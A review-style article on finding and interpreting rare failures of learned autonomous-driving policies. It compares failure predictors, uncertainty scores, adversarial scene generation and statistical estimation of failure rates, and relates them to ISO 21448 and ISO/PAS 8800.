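*Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (Vardhan and Sztipanovits, 2022) repeated the method on a learned controller that brakes a car for an obstacle 100 metres ahead. The first task varied only the car's initial speed, and the second also included a patch of road with different grip. The table gives the average number of runs needed to find one failure.

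| | Random testing | Failure predictor | Mixture model | Predictor and mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed only** | 10,738 | 6 | 3,991 | 3 |
| **Speed and changing grip** | 22,252 | 36 | 4 | 5 |

The gain is again very large, although prediction is easy when speed is the only variable. Vardhan and Sztipanovits also found that the predictor's quality varied greatly between training runs. A policy can get worse during training, so its earlier failures may have little in common with those of the finished version.

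They added the mixture model to make the search less dependent on the training record. It describes the known failures as a few bell-shaped clusters and draws new situations from them. It can also add failures found during the search or cases supplied by experts. On its own it did badly in the first task, and they explain that such a model performs worse when the recorded failures lie far from the real ones. Alternating between the two models worked well in both tasks.

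Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, replaced the random batches with a search that changes a scenario step by step to raise its predicted probability of failure. They report that this search found 50% more failures than Uesato and colleagues' sampling across a parking task, a humanoid and a self-driving car.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, found two problems with this line of work on the same three tasks. First, many training failures are out of date. The researchers reran the recorded scenarios with the finished policies, and their counts imply that about 60% of the recorded parking failures and about 38% of the self-driving car's no longer occurred. The self-driving car also failed in 291 scenarios that an earlier version had passed. Some of these changes may be chance, because the same scenario can end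 differently in two runs. Second, a search that starts from known failures can return them unchanged. In one of the researchers' own searches, 33 of about 37 failures were exact copies of recorded ones, so the researchers counted only new failures.

### A learned predictor against an uncertainty score

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) compared the two in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*. Their policy chose a speed and steering angle from camera images and the car's recent movements. They split about 150,000 recorded sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts, and used one to train the policy, one to train the predictor and one to test both. They trained the predictor on separate data because a policy's errors on its own training data are unusually small.

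They defined a failure as a large enough difference from the human driver at any moment in the next two seconds. Their strictest limits were 5 degrees of steering or 2 km/h, and their loosest were 10 degrees or 5 km/h. They let a human take over in the highest-risk scenes for a fixed share of the time and measured how many failures this prevented. Choosing those scenes with the predictor prevented significantly more failures than choosing them with a Monte Carlo dropout score.

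Hecker and colleagues show the size of that advantage only in a graph. The numbers they report compare the predictor with having the human take over at regular intervals. When the human drove a quarter of the time, the predictor improved safety over regular takeovers by 19% with the strictest limits and 154% with the loosest.

The result has limited use for finding dangerous driving. The policy failed more often at junctions, partly because it had no route and couldn't know which way the driver would turn. A predictor can learn to expect large errors at junctions, whereas the dropout runs may all produce a similar compromise between turning and going straight. The predictor's advantage may therefore come partly from uncertainty about the route, but a real car would know its route. The test was also open-loop, so it doesn't show how many of the differences would have led to a collision.

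### Looking inside the network

Some newer predictors use a policy's internal activations, the numbers its inner layers compute on the way to an output. These activations might be unusual even when the outputs hardly vary. The evidence comes from robot arms, not driving. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to raise an alarm before a robot failed, using the activations of two robot policies that follow written instructions. They trained it only on the steps before each failure, because later steps would teach it to recognise attempts that had already failed.

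Each method's score is the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Guessing would score 20% at best. The new method scored 67.8% on the kinds of task in its training data and 39.0% on a whole skill left out of that data, such as stacking objects. STAC, an existing method, resembles an uncertainty score because it checks whether a robot's planned actions are consistent. It scored 24.6% and 21.5% on the same two tests.

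In these tests, the activations contained signs of failure that the consistency of the actions did not reveal. But the large drop on new skills suggests that much of what the predictor learned was specific to the failures it had seen. To use this method on a driving policy, a tester would need recorded failures and access to the network's inner layers, and would have to check whether it works for driving at all.

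### Tracing back from a human takeover

Records of safety drivers taking over from an automated car can reveal failures where the policy showed no uncertainty. However, takeovers are rare, and some have nothing to do with the policy. The mistake may also have happened several seconds before the takeover.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, some of whom also worked on the left-turn policy with ten networks, look for the moment when another road user first did something unfamiliar. Image-novelty and attention-map monitors examine camera images, but this method examines movements:

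1. Train a model on the policy's training history to predict how other road users move.
2. For each moment before the takeover, generate 1,000 positions that each road user might reach one second later.
3. Compare these with the position the road user really reached. If the model gives that position a probability below 0.01%, the behaviour counts as unfamiliar.
4. Take the earliest unfamiliar moment as the start of the problem. If there is none, class the takeover as unrelated to the policy.

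In one example, the model expected a pedestrian to give way, but the pedestrian sped up. The method marks that moment as the start of the problem, rather than the later moment when the driver took over.

Zhou and colleagues rebuilt takeovers from robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou in a simulator and retrained a policy on fewer than 5% of them. The policy then passed 82% of tests with pedestrians or cyclists rushing across the road and 81% of those with a car cutting in. A policy retrained on plain replays of the recordings passed 55% and 58%, respectively. Starting the rebuilt scene at the moment of takeover brought almost no improvement. Zhou and colleagues used the scenes for training, but a tester could start a search from the same moments.

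The fourth step can discard the confident failures that a tester most wants to keep. A policy that has learned the wrong lesson from plentiful data may turn in front of a car that is behaving normally. If a human then takes over, the method detects nothing unfamiliar and classes the takeover as unrelated to the policy. Zhou and colleagues report that it correctly classed 92.5% of "casual" takeovers as unrelated. But these were 2,400 moments from normal driving, not real takeovers, so the test can't measure how many genuine policy failures the method would discard.

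### Attacking a fast copy of the planner

A search can move another car directly towards a collision if it can calculate how the planner will respond to each small change. For a planner that uses camera images, this would require new images after every change. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) needed about 1.4 hours of GPU time to produce one short scene, and one attack takes around 60 attempts.

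They therefore built a copy of the planner that needs no images. It keeps the part of the original network that chooses the path, with its weights unchanged. A small new network replaces the camera processing and supplies the positions of vehicles and lanes from the simulation. The search adjusts the other car's steering and acceleration to bring it towards the copy's planned path. It also sorts the attacks by timing and angle of approach and keeps the best of each kind, so it doesn't keep returning the same collision. Finally, it rejects any scene in which no path would let the tested car escape after a one-second delay, which removed 15% of the attacks.

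Seyam and colleagues used about 30 hours of processor time to find 50 scenes, plus 70 hours to turn them into video. They estimate that searching with the real planner would have taken 4,300 hours. When they tested the original planners on the finished scenes, SparseDrive hit the attacking car in 32 of the 50 and DiffusionDrive in 26.

On ordinary recorded scenes, 60% of the collisions that the copy predicted for SparseDrive also occurred with the real planner, as did 67% for DiffusionDrive. These figures correspond to enrichments of 38 and 51, far above those of the uncertainty scores in earlier experiments. But the copy starts from the true positions of the other vehicles and predicts a path that the tester can check for collisions, so it is closer to a low-compute simulation than to an uncertainty score. It also missed 43% of SparseDrive's collisions and 46% of DiffusionDrive's.

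The copy cannot reproduce failures in which the real planner fails to detect a vehicle, because the copy always receives the vehicle's position. Seyam and colleagues checked how much this matters on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test with realistic images. They counted a vehicle as detected if the planner's detection rate for it was at least 50% at distances of 5 to 35 metres. The planner had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's collisions and 95.8% of SparseDrive's. Raising the threshold to 70% lowered DiffusionDrive's share to 89.3%.

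Most of these collisions were therefore not caused by a vehicle missing from the planner's input. However, Seyam and colleagues did not measure whether the planners were uncertain. A planner can also detect a car but misjudge its speed. NeuroNCAP's three kinds of scenario involve stationary, oncoming and crossing vehicles, not a motorcycle hidden behind a van.

### The tester's own statistical model

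Bayesian optimisation chooses each test based on all the results so far. It uses a statistical model of the outcome, often a Gaussian process (also known as Kriging). For an untested scenario, the model gives a predicted outcome μ and an uncertainty σ. The uncertainty is small near tested scenarios and grows with distance from them.

Suppose the outcome is the smallest gap between the car and any other road user, in metres. One common rule is to run the scenario with the lowest value of:

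μ − κ × σ

The number κ sets how much the search favours scenarios it knows little about. The following made-up left turns use κ = 2:

| Untested scenario | Predicted gap μ | Uncertainty σ | μ − 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow car, dry road** | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| **Tram, wet road** | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| **Distant car, dry road** | 6.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The tester runs the tram scenario first because the model's prediction for it is the least certain, even though the predicted gap isn't the smallest. If the measured gap is 3.4 metres, the model's predictions about trams become much more certain, and the tester runs the slow car scenario next. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) describes the same kind of loop, in which a model guides the choice of tests and the results refine the model.

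σ reflects gaps in the testing, not in the policy's training, so the search would run the tram scenario even if the policy were completely sure of its decision there. Bayesian optimisation can therefore find failures where the policy is confident. But it needs a graded outcome, such as distance, and it works poorly when a scenario has many adjustable features, because almost every scenario is then far from all earlier tests. It also assumes that similar scenarios have similar outcomes. If the car crashes only when a van hides the motorcycle completely, safe runs with a slightly smaller van may make the model wrongly confident that the larger van is safe too.

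### Comparisons with equal numbers of simulations

Xu and colleagues ran the closest thing to a fair comparison. They had each method choose 50 scenarios, then used a simulator to count how many caused new failures. Their predictor, DreamTest, learns from the training record how a whole episode unfolds, including the policy's action at each step. It then predicts several ways an episode could unfold and averages the predicted chance of failure across them.

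| New failures in 50 runs | Parking | Humanoid | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DreamTest with its best search** | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| **Best other predictor with its best search** | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| **Kriging, highest-ranked scenarios** | 1.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| **Random testing** | 0.5 | at most 4 | under 1 |

DreamTest's advantage over the best other predictor is statistically significant for parking and the self-driving car, but not for the humanoid. Xu and colleagues fitted the Kriging model once to the training record and did not update it after each run, so its figures do not test Bayesian optimisation. The equal budget excludes the time spent training the predictors, which for DreamTest was between 20 minutes and an hour for each of ten models.

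No study appears to have included a policy's uncertainty score in a comparison like this. Hecker and colleagues came closest, but they gave both methods the same amount of human driving rather than the same number of simulations. The choice of signal therefore depends mostly on what the tester has available and which failures they want to find.

| Signal | Access needed | Main cost | Known failures needed? | Can it find confident failures? |
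|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy's uncertainty score** | Policy outputs, and for some scores the training procedure | One or more network runs per decision | No | No |
| **Distance to a collision** | None | A simulation of every candidate | No | Yes, if near misses lead towards them |
| **Learned failure predictor** | Training records or past test results | Minutes to hours of training, then little per scenario | Yes, but weaker versions can supply them | Yes, if they resemble the recorded failures |
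| **Predictor using activations** | The network's inner layers | Collecting and labelling failures | Yes | Possibly, but the evidence is from robot arms |
| **Human takeovers** | Drive recordings, and the training history to trace causes | Many kilometres of supervised driving | Yes, the takeovers themselves | Yes, but tracing may discard those in familiar traffic |
| **Copy of the planner** | The planner's weights and internal features | About 30 processor hours for 50 scenes, plus video | No | Yes, if the error is in planning |
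| **Tester's statistical model** | None | Enough simulations to fit the model | No, if outcomes are graded | Yes, if similar scenarios have similar outcomes |

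## What does a failure found this way show about the policy?

A failure in a simulator at first shows only that one run ended badly, whichever signal led to it. The cause may be the policy, chance, another road user or the simulator itself. Even when the policy is clearly at fault, the failure shows that the policy can fail in that scenario, but not how often it fails in traffic.

### Does it happen again?

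The easiest way to check a failure is to rerun the scenario with nothing changed. Planners that sample their paths from random noise can drive differently each time, and so can any policy if the simulator's timing varies slightly between runs. A search makes this problem worse because it goes through thousands of runs and keeps the ones that failed, including those that failed by chance.

Suppose a scenario ends in a collision 80% of the time. The policy clearly has a problem there, but a rule that all five reruns must fail would discard the scenario about two times in three, since the chance of five failures is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. It is better to record the share of reruns that fail, excluding the original run because the search selected it for failing.

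Testers often shorten a scenario so that it starts just before the failure. Li, Sifakis and colleagues warn in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) that a driving system may behave differently when a test starts partway through a manoeuvre than when it reaches the same point by itself. A tester who shortens a scenario therefore has to confirm that the short version fails too.

### Could a competent driver have avoided it?

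A test is unfair if it puts the car in a situation the car could not have handled. Li and colleagues call this false rejection. They cite a manual analysis of 192 accidents produced by AV-Fuzzer, a search tool that makes other vehicles react to the tested car. The other vehicles were responsible for 151 (79%). In another method, the other vehicles started at random positions and kept a constant speed, and they were responsible for all 1,109 accidents.

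For a car that must give way at a junction or merge, Li and colleagues work out when a safe option exists. Let x be the car's distance from the point where the two routes meet, v its speed, and d the distance of the other vehicle, which approaches at the speed limit L. The car has a safe option if it can do either of these:

- stop in time: braking distance at speed v ≤ x
- go first: time to cover x while accelerating ≤ d / L, with enough room afterwards to brake behind any vehicle ahead

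Suppose the car travels at 15 metres per second, brakes at 5 m/s² and accelerates at 2 m/s². It needs 22.5 metres to stop. If the test starts it 20 metres from the meeting point, it can't stop in time and has to go first, which takes 1.23 seconds. Another vehicle approaching at 20 metres per second must then be at least 24.6 metres away. If the search places that vehicle at 22 metres, the collision says nothing about the policy. (A real check needs larger margins, because these conditions ignore the lengths of the vehicles.)

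*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for steering as well as braking by also calculating how far the cars could move apart sideways in the time left before impact. It searches for scenarios that are physically solvable but still make the tested policy fail.

However, their limit assumes that vehicles react instantly. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² needs 16 metres to stop, but with a one-second delay it needs 31. If the car starts 20 metres away, it can physically avoid the collision, but not if its driver takes a second to react. The tester has to decide which standard the policy should meet and state it with the result.

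### Did the other road users behave plausibly?

A tester learns little from a collision, even an avoidable one, if it depends on another driver behaving as no real driver would. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) limits this by training a model on recorded traffic. Every half second, the model assigns a probability to each of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate for the attacking vehicle. From the 20 most likely, the search picks the one that brings the vehicle closest to the tested car. It heavily penalizes any choice that would make a crash unavoidable, according to a second network.

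This keeps each step plausible, but the whole drive may still be implausible. Many drivers make a slightly odd choice once, but a driver who makes the most threatening of 20 plausible choices ten times in a row may be very rare. The network that estimates whether a crash is avoidable can also be wrong, especially in situations that were rare in its training data.

The choice of simulated traffic can change the results more than the tested policy does. In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a simple rule-based driver from recorded starting scenes. It collided in 0.3% of runs when the other cars followed the same rules and in 3.8% when an aggressive learned policy drove them. The tested driver was at fault in 0.1% of runs both times, so nearly all the extra collisions came from the change in traffic.

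Wu and colleagues also trained a generator to place one vehicle where it was likely to cause trouble. Averaged over 12 combinations of tested policy and traffic, the tested car collided in 4.20% of the resulting scenarios but was judged at fault in only 0.97%. Their definition of fault is crude, though. The tested car is at fault only if its front hits something while it is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second. If the car turns left across traffic and an oncoming van hits its side, the policy isn't blamed. An automatic rule can sort thousands of collisions, but someone should check a sample of those classified as not the policy's fault.

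### Does it fail in another simulator?

In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested three lane-keeping policies in the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. The policies were DAVE-2; ViT, which uses a newer type of image network; and TCP, which also receives a planned route. They searched for failures by varying the shape of the road, and a policy failed if the car strayed more than 2.2 metres from the centre of its lane. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same policy stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in BeamNG and Donkey.

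The researchers took a sample of the failures from each search and reran each one five times in every simulator the search had not used. They counted a failure as valid only if all the reruns failed. On average, only 47% of the sampled failures from single-simulator searches were valid. All the policies had driven 16 simpler roads in every simulator without failing, so the disagreement between simulators doesn't come from a policy being unable to drive in one of them at all.

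Some of the other 53% may have failed in four reruns out of five, so this figure mixes disagreement between simulators with ordinary variation between runs. It is still a reason to be cautious about failure counts from a single simulator.

Sorokin and colleagues then ran every test in two simulators during the search and favoured roads on which both gave similar results. On average, 70% of the failures found this way were valid in the third simulator. The comparison with single-simulator searches somewhat favours this method, because its failures had to survive five further reruns while those from a single simulator had to survive ten. The result also depended heavily on the policy. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of DAVE-2's failures and 98% of ViT's were valid, but only 25% of TCP's. For TCP, BeamNG and Udacity were the better pair, at 80%. A tester can't know in advance which pair will work,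 and searches in a single simulator generally found more failures in total.

If a failure occurs in all three simulators, that is good evidence, but not proof, that it is real. All three showed an asphalt road on green grass in sunshine, so they could misrepresent real roads in the same way. A failure that occurs in only one simulator may also be real, so it is worth testing on a track before the tester discards it. For example, BeamNG models how a vehicle's body bends and the other two do not, so a failure that depends on bending would appear only in BeamNG.

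### How far does one failure generalise?

A long list of failures may show only a few weaknesses in the policy. Li and colleagues cite a search tool, DoppelTest, that produced 52 accidents in 330 scenarios. Only four were distinct, and the other 48 differed from them just in objects that should not have affected the tested car's driving.

A policy that passes a hard test may still fail easier ones. Li and colleagues tested eight driving systems at junctions, merges and lane changes, varying the distances to the other vehicles. Each of the four learned systems sometimes passed a test but failed another with more room. This happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests in the types of scenario affected. Among the four systems built from separate modules, only Baidu Apollo had such failures. Earlier work they cite found that just rotating a scene on the map could turn a pass into a failure. A tester therefore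 has to run neighbouring scenarios, including easier ones, to find out how far a weakness extends.

A failure may be even weaker evidence about other policies. Wu and colleagues tuned their generator separately for each combination of policies. They report, without giving figures, that the tuning mainly finds one policy's failures and does not transfer to unseen policies. Scenarios chosen by an uncertainty score probably have the same limitation, because the score comes from one policy's outputs. Closely related policies may share more failures, as Uesato and colleagues assumed when they learned from earlier versions of the same policy.

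Scenarios chosen because one policy fails in them bias a comparison with another policy. If developers collect 100 scenarios in which policy A fails and run policy B on them, A starts with a score of zero. B will look better even if it fails just as often as A in other scenarios. A fair comparison needs scenarios chosen without regard to either policy, or an equally thorough search for failures of each.

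### Why the failure rate in the search is not the policy's failure rate

Suppose a tester scores a large random sample of ordinary scenarios by the policy's uncertainty and flags the most uncertain 10%. The tester then runs 1,000 scenarios drawn at random from the flagged group and 1,000 drawn at random from the rest.

| | Share of ordinary scenarios | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Share × rate |
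|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Most uncertain 10%** | 0.1 | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 1.5% |
| **Other 90%** | 0.9 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 1.8% |
| **Together** | 1 | 2,000 | 170 | 8.5% (raw) | 3.3% (weighted) |

The raw rate of 8.5% reflects the tester's decision to spend half the tests on a tenth of the scenarios. If all 2,000 tests had been in the flagged group, it would have been about 15% for the same policy. The policy's failure rate comes from weighting each group by how common it is:

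failure rate = Σ (share of ordinary scenarios in group) × (failures in group / tests in group)

Here that gives 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.033, or 3.3%. Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, which makes the same correction for each situation separately.

The score is informative, since the failure rate in the flagged group is about 4.5 times the overall rate. But the other 90% of scenarios contribute 1.8 of the 3.3 percentage points in the weighted rate, so a tester who looked only at the flagged scenarios would miss about 55% of all failures.

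Some tests must therefore be drawn at random from low-score scenarios. Without them, the tester would know only that the flagged group adds about 1.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The other 90% of scenarios could fail at any rate from zero to 100%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 91.5%. The score can't narrow this range because it doesn't indicate failures where the policy is confident.

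The best way to divide the tests also depends on whether the goal is to find failures or to measure their rate. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.41 percentage points, and 93% of its variance comes from the low-score tests. Drawing all 2,000 scenarios at random would have given a standard error of 0.40 points but found only about 66 failures instead of 170. Running about 440 flagged and 1,560 low-score scenarios would lower the standard error to 0.36 points and still find about 97 failures.

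The formula works only if the tests in each group are a random sample of that group. Adaptive stress testing and evolutionary searches don't produce such a sample, because they keep altering scenarios until the policy fails. Their failures are useful for repairing the policy, but the tester has to leave them out of this calculation. The shares must also match ordinary driving. If the original pool contained unusually many night drives, the weighted rate gives night drives too much weight.

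### What follows when no failure is found

Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance that n independent random tests all end safely, to 5% gives the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 safe tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

The bound applies only to the scenarios from which the tests were a random sample. If 1,000 random tests within the flagged 10% all end safely, the failure rate in that group is probably below 0.3%, so the group adds at most 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate. But if the policy still fails in 2% of the other scenarios, its overall failure rate is about 1.8%, six times the 0.3% bound.

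The unflagged scenarios can be assumed safer than the flagged ones only if the score ranks scenarios correctly, which the low-score tests are there to check. If the tester runs only the 1,000 highest-scoring scenarios, or lets a search choose each test based on earlier results, the tests aren't a random sample even of the flagged group.

If 1,000 random tests in each group end safely, the tester can combine the results to bound the overall failure rate. In the worst case, all the remaining failures are in the low-score group, which gives an upper bound of 0.9 × 0.3%, or 0.27%. If the 2,000 tests had instead been drawn at random from all scenarios and ended safely, the bound would have been 0.15%. Concentrating tests on high scores can therefore be a disadvantage when the aim is to show that failures are rare.

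The tests must also be independent. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, examined networks that detect cars in laser measurements. They rejected detections with high uncertainty and checked whether the share of wrong detections among the rest stayed below set limits. Successive measurements in one recorded drive are very similar, so thousands of them may amount to only a few independent tests. When they counted each recorded sequence as one test, neither dataset was large enough to show that the detector met any of the limits. Similarly, 1,000 variations on one left turn can't support a bound for all left turns.

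### Why retraining makes the old scores out of date

Developers usually retrain a policy on the failures that testers find. Ruan and colleagues report that retraining on avoidable failures consistently lowered crash rates. The retrained policy should be less uncertain in the scenarios it trained on, but its decisions and uncertainty may also change elsewhere. If the tester keeps the old uncertainty scores, the list still starts with weaknesses that may be gone and omits any new ones.

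Suppose retraining lowers the failure rate in the old flagged group from 15% to 3%, but raises it in the rest from 2% to 2.5%. A tester who runs only the old flagged group will report that failures fell by 80%, although the overall rate fell by only 23%, from 3.3% to 2.55%. Xu and colleagues found new failures of this kind when they compared a finished driving policy with its earlier versions.

After retraining, the tester has to recompute the scores with the new policy, flag the tenth of scenarios that now score highest, and draw new random tests from both the flagged and unflagged groups. If the score comes from an ensemble, every member needs the new training data; otherwise the ensemble still measures the old policy's uncertainty. The scenarios used in retraining are still worth running to confirm the repair, but they can't show how well the policy handles scenarios it hasn't trained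 on.

Any fixed threshold also needs a new check. When Patel and Jung applied a threshold chosen for one detector to another, the share of wrong detections exceeded the limit in some of their tests. This evidence is limited because the two detectors also used different sensors and datasets, and because the analysis assumes that successive measurements are independent. Patel and Jung found the same problem when they moved a threshold from clear weather to rain, even though the score separated right detections from wrong ones at least as well in rain. A score can therefore keep its ability to rank cases even when the same threshold no longer gives the same share of wrong detections.

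### What do safety standards ask for?

The main international standard on this subject is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, for example because the system perceives its surroundings incorrectly or makes an unsuitable decision. ISO notes that these causes are particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, and has separate requirements for known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

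*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises those requirements. The manufacturer sets acceptance criteria for the risk that remains, then has to show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets them. The recommended methods include exploring real traffic and testing a fleet of vehicles over a long period. The manufacturer also has to keep monitoring the vehicles after release.

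One example in the standard is automatic emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end collision if it brakes for no reason. The criterion is that such braking must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If humans cause one such collision every B kilometres, and unintended braking follows the usual statistical model for rare events, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 × B kilometres without any unintended braking. This is the 3/n bound with distance in place of tests, and the driving must represent normal use. Betschinske and colleagues examined many proposals for reducing the distance and concluded that none could fully replace field testing.

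An uncertainty-guided search can turn unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones, which the manufacturer can then analyse and repair. It can't by itself show that those that remain unknown are rare enough. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a standard for scenario-based testing, includes guidance on constrained random testing to identify unknown critical scenarios and on checking whether a simulator is suitable.

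Neither the contents list of ISO 21448 nor the summary by Betschinske and colleagues gives a policy's uncertainty score a specific role. A manufacturer can use such a score but would have to justify it like any other method. Patel and Jung show what that might involve. They treat a result from one condition as evidence about another, such as rain, only after a test in the second condition. They note that the standard's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment and doesn't cover what holds in a different one.

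A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. According to Patel and Jung, if an AI system meets its safety requirements for only part of its possible inputs, developers must identify this and report it to those responsible for the larger system. A group of scenarios with a high measured failure rate could be such a case, whether or not the policy's uncertainty score is high there. But ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't settle what failure rate is acceptable. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into requirements for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has yet done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over.
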